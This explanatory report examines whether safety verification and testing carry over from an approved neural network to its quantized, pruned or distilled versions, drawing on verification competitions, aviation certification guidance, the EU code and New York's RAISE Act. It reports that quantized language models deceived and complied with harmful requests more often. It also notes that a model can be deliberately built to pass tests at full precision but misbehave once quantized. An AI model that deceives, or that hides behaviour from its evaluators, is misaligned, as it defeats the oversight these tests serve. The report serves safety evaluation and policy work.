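The largest network in the 2025 verification competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 queries about it, with 17 proofs and one counterexample. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model by today's standards, has about 50 times as many parameters.

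Language models are also harder to verify because they are transformers, which repeatedly compare the parts of their input with one another. Those comparisons are harder to bound than a ReLU. The competition includes queries about two transformers that classify small images and have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, to make verification feasible. α,β-CROWN settled only 125 of 200 queries about changes of one colour level. The designers had already removed the easiest queries, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher. Llama-2-7B-Chat is more than 90,000 times as large as either classifier. Some other competition networks that contain transformers are larger than these two, but they have only four or five inputs, compared with 3,072 for the classifiers.

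A set of queries called safeNLP comes closest to verifying a language model. In safeNLP, the model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses them to detect, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. For each query, a verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer for every input in a box containing several rewordings of a sentence. One verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled all 1,080 queries, proving 433 and finding counterexamples to 647. The proofs cover the classifier, which could serve as a filter in front of a chatbot, but not the language model.

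Three verifiers settled all 186 queries on the small ACAS Xu control networks within the time limit. If the derived networks were no harder to verify, and the verifier could model their arithmetic, checking all the properties again would take at most six hours.

### Safety tests before and after quantization

A typical safety test sends a language model a few hundred harmful requests and counts how often it complies. If the model refuses all 300 requests drawn at random, its true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. An attacker, who doesn't choose requests at random, may succeed much more often.

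*Jagged Robustness* (2026) compares a model with three quantized versions of it on four tests. The 4-bit integer version deceived significantly more often and, to a lesser extent, fulfilled more harmful requests. All three quantized versions did worse than the original on real users' vague or subjective requests, and the 4-bit version did worst. But every version still scored high on following explicit instructions, so an engineer who checked only those scores would have missed the damage.

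The paper concludes that these behaviours degrade independently, so for approval, a good result on one safety test can't substitute for results on the others. This evidence is limited because the sample size was 300, which makes a measured rate of 10% uncertain by about three percentage points either way, and because another language model labelled the answers. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) gives a related warning in its title.

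Totals can also hide changes in individual answers, as they did for certificates. Suppose the original model complies with 15 of 300 harmful requests and the quantized version with 24. Quantization may have turned 12 refusals into compliance and 3 compliant answers into refusals. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.5% of the time. But 22 changes toward compliance and 13 toward refusal would produce the same totals, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The second case is weaker evidence of a general decline, although more than twice as many answers changed. An evaluator should therefore report the changes in each direction as well as the two totals.

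*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) examines whether rounding does more harm than matched random changes to the model. If it doesn't, the main problem would be the general fragility of the model's safety behaviour rather than the rounding method, and any modification of similar size would call for new tests.

Studies disagree about whether quantization makes a model more or less safe. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that it usually makes a model less safe but can also make it refuse more often. The paper cites *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) for the finding that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness, while coarser compression does worse. It also cites 2025 work that found considerable vulnerabilities remaining at 4 bits.

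Part of the disagreement may come from what each test counts. A model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones that sound dangerous, in which case it has become more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) compares quantized models with their originals on four benchmarks, including one of multiple-choice questions about safety and one of 939 instructions that a model should refuse. A quantized model could still recognize what is unsafe, and so pass the first, but comply with more of the instructions in the second. The paper also tests harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic, since a result in one language may not hold in another.

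*Q-resafe* (2025) tries to repair the damage quantization does to a model's safety. It measures how often harmful instructions succeed against Llama-2-7B-Chat and its quantized versions, then patches the quantized versions. Patching changes the weights again, so the patched model needs its own tests.

Someone can also deliberately build a model that passes its tests at full precision but misbehaves once quantized, so testing the original will not catch the problem.

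Approval of a large model is even weaker evidence about a student distilled from it. The student may copy its teacher's mistakes, as Mason-Williams and colleagues found, but it is less certain to copy the teacher's good behaviour. For instance, if the training examples include no harmful requests, the student isn't trained on the teacher's refusals of such requests.

### What aviation guidance asks for

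The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which runs on board. Engineers may quantize or prune the network when converting the first into the second. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that such conversions can affect performance, and recommends treating the converted model as a black box and verifying it on the target hardware.

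EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02, lists what an applicant must show again when an approved model moves to a new computing platform. All eleven listed implementation objectives, IMP-01 to IMP-11, apply again. The applicant can take credit for earlier work on the learning-process objectives, LM-01 to LM-15, and on most data objectives. This division is sensible for quantization after training, which changes neither the training data nor how it was collected.

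Retraining probably loses much of that credit. When an applicant retrains an existing model for a new task, the concept paper applies all fifteen of those learning objectives and the eleven implementation objectives. Retraining after pruning keeps the task the same, but it also produces new weights through a new learning process. The case for crediting a distilled student is even weaker, since it is a newly trained model.

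A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing more detailed guidance, ARP6983 / ED-324. Its central requirement for implementation is "semantics preservation", meaning that the onboard model must preserve the trained model's behaviour. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) interprets this as exact reproduction, which would rule out almost any quantization after training.

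Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a looser reading. They point out that an applicant could repeat every verification step on the onboard model, or reproduce the training software's arithmetic bit for bit, which is very costly. Their alternative is to set aside a margin before compression:

original's error + largest change in any prediction ≤ permitted error

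In one of the paper's test cases, a model estimates a helicopter's weight. The original model's average absolute error is 0.053, and the limit is 0.07. If compression changes no prediction by more than 0.017, the average error can't rise by more than 0.017, so the compressed onboard model stays within the limit. The paper derives a similar allowance for each of eight accuracy measures, the smallest being 0.008. This applies the transfer rule to averages over a test set instead of a property of every input.

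The table shows the largest measured change for each number format, both in this network and in one that estimates the loads on an aircraft. A bfloat16 number is a 32-bit floating-point number cut to 16 bits.

| Format | Weight estimator (allowance 0.008) | Load estimator (allowance 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the flight processor | 0.0000007, passes | 0.0000007, passes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003, passes | 0.002, passes |
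| bfloat16 | 0.02, fails | 0.01, fails |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004, passes | 0.002, passes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002, passes | 0.01, fails |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fails | 0.03, fails |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03, fails | 0.1, fails |

Two of the load estimator's results count as failures even though the reported value, 0.01, is below the allowance of 0.015. The paper gives only one significant digit, so the true values may be higher. As with the transfer rule, a compressed network that fails may still meet every limit, and the applicant could check this by measuring its accuracy directly.

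A more serious weakness of a pass is that a larger change could occur on an untested input. Valot and colleagues measured the changes on 4,288 samples for one network and 2,000 for the other. They suggest that future work might prove that the limit holds instead. Programs such as QEBVerif can already analyze small ReLU networks like the load estimator together with their quantized versions.

Valot and colleagues also found that ONNX, a widely used file format for neural networks, doesn't fully specify the arithmetic. For example, it records that a number is an 8-bit integer, but not what should happen when a result exceeds 127, the highest value an 8-bit integer can hold. One device might clamp the result at 127 while another wraps round to −128. A proof that assumed clamping would not apply to the second device, even though both run the same file. A working group is drafting a stricter version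 of the format for safety-related uses.

None of this guidance was binding by early December 2026. EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, according to EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring its framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

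ED-324 is still a draft, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee had earlier aimed for June. The first issue will leave out many neural policies. It will cover only supervised learning that finishes before deployment, and will exclude systems in the two most critical of aviation's assurance levels, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slide presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It therefore won't cover policies trained by reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards for its actions. EUROCAE expects to publish, by the end of June 2027, an analysis of what such policies would need. The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table, which is supervised learning, but a collision-avoidance system would qualify only if its assurance level were low enough.

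Another standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), deals with proofs more directly. It is a voluntary international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

### The European code and New York's law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those it classes as posing "systemic risk". These providers can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. The European Commission notes that this chapter concerns only a small number of providers, so a small enough model may fall outside it, even if it was derived from a model that the chapter covers.

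For models that the chapter does cover, the code requires evaluation by independent outsiders, but a provider can skip this by showing that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. This exemption could matter a great deal after compression. According to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, it depends on comparable benchmark results and on similarities in other characteristics, such as architecture. Providers can also be exempt from publishing summaries of their safety reports for models that are "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

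A quantized copy meets these criteria more easily than almost any other model. It has the same architecture as the original, comes from the same provider if the provider made it, and often has nearly the same benchmark scores. A distilled student with a different architecture would qualify less easily. The choice of benchmark matters because, in *Jagged Robustness*, the 4-bit version scored close to the original on following explicit instructions but not on deception. A provider who relies on the exemption should therefore compare the two versions on every safety behaviour that the original's approval covered.

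New York first included distilled models in its law on advanced AI, then took them out. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the original RAISE Act covered "frontier models", trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and smaller models distilled from them at a computing cost of more than $5 million. The governor signed that version in December 2025, but had already negotiated changes to it with the legislature.

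The amended act drops the clause about distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A student now counts as a frontier model only if it meets the general definition itself. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a large model and 10²⁴ on a student. The original act would have covered the student if it cost more than $5 million to produce. The amended act doesn't cover it merely because it was distilled from a frontier model. The status of a quantized or pruned copy is less clear, since its weights still come from the large training run and one could argue that it is the same model in another format.

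The amended act also reserves its heavier duties, including publishing safety protocols, for large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million). According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Document | Treatment of a derived model | Binding? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
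| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Implementation objectives apply again on a new platform, with credit for most work on data and learning | No | Published; Issue 03 proposed |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | The onboard model must preserve the trained model's behaviour | No | Draft |
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluation, unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that complies | No, but it supports compliance with a binding law | Published in July 2025 |
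| RAISE Act, as amended | Distillation from a frontier model no longer brings a model within the act | Yes, once in force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Test every derived model, or rely on the original?

Testing every derived model examines the model that people will actually use and requires no assumption about how compression affects behaviour. The evidence from language models gives little support for any such assumption. Automated tests also take far less computation than training. Four tests of 300 prompts each need only 1,200 answers from each version.

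Other parts of an assessment cost much more, especially when outside experts spend weeks looking for weaknesses. A provider may offer the same model in several formats. Anyone can quantize a model whose weights are public, and the original developer can't test versions that other people will make later. Requiring a full assessment of every version could discourage developers from releasing small models that are cheaper to run and no more dangerous.

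The original model's results are more informative about some risks than others. Rounding a model's weights is unlikely to give it new knowledge of, say, how to make a weapon, so if evaluators found that the original lacked this knowledge, the quantized version probably lacks it too. But that holds only if the evaluators got past the original's refusals. If the original had the knowledge but refused to provide it, a quantized version that refuses less often could reveal it. The argument is also weaker for a distilled student, because its developer may have added training data that wasn't used to train the teacher.

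EASA's division of the work suggests a reasonable compromise for quantized language models. A developer could keep the evidence about the original model's training data and the capabilities it lacks, but repeat the tests of refusal, deception and other behaviour on each quantized version before releasing it. Someone who quantizes a public model would have to run those tests themselves. A student model trained from new weights should go through the whole assessment.

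Evaluators still have to run these behavioural tests on the derived model, even if the original passed with a margin. Suppose the limit on compliance with harmful requests is 5% and the original complies with 2%. The derived model stays within the limit on those requests if compression turns refusal into compliance on no more than 3% of them. But measuring that share requires sending the same requests to the derived model and judging its answers, which already shows how often it complies.
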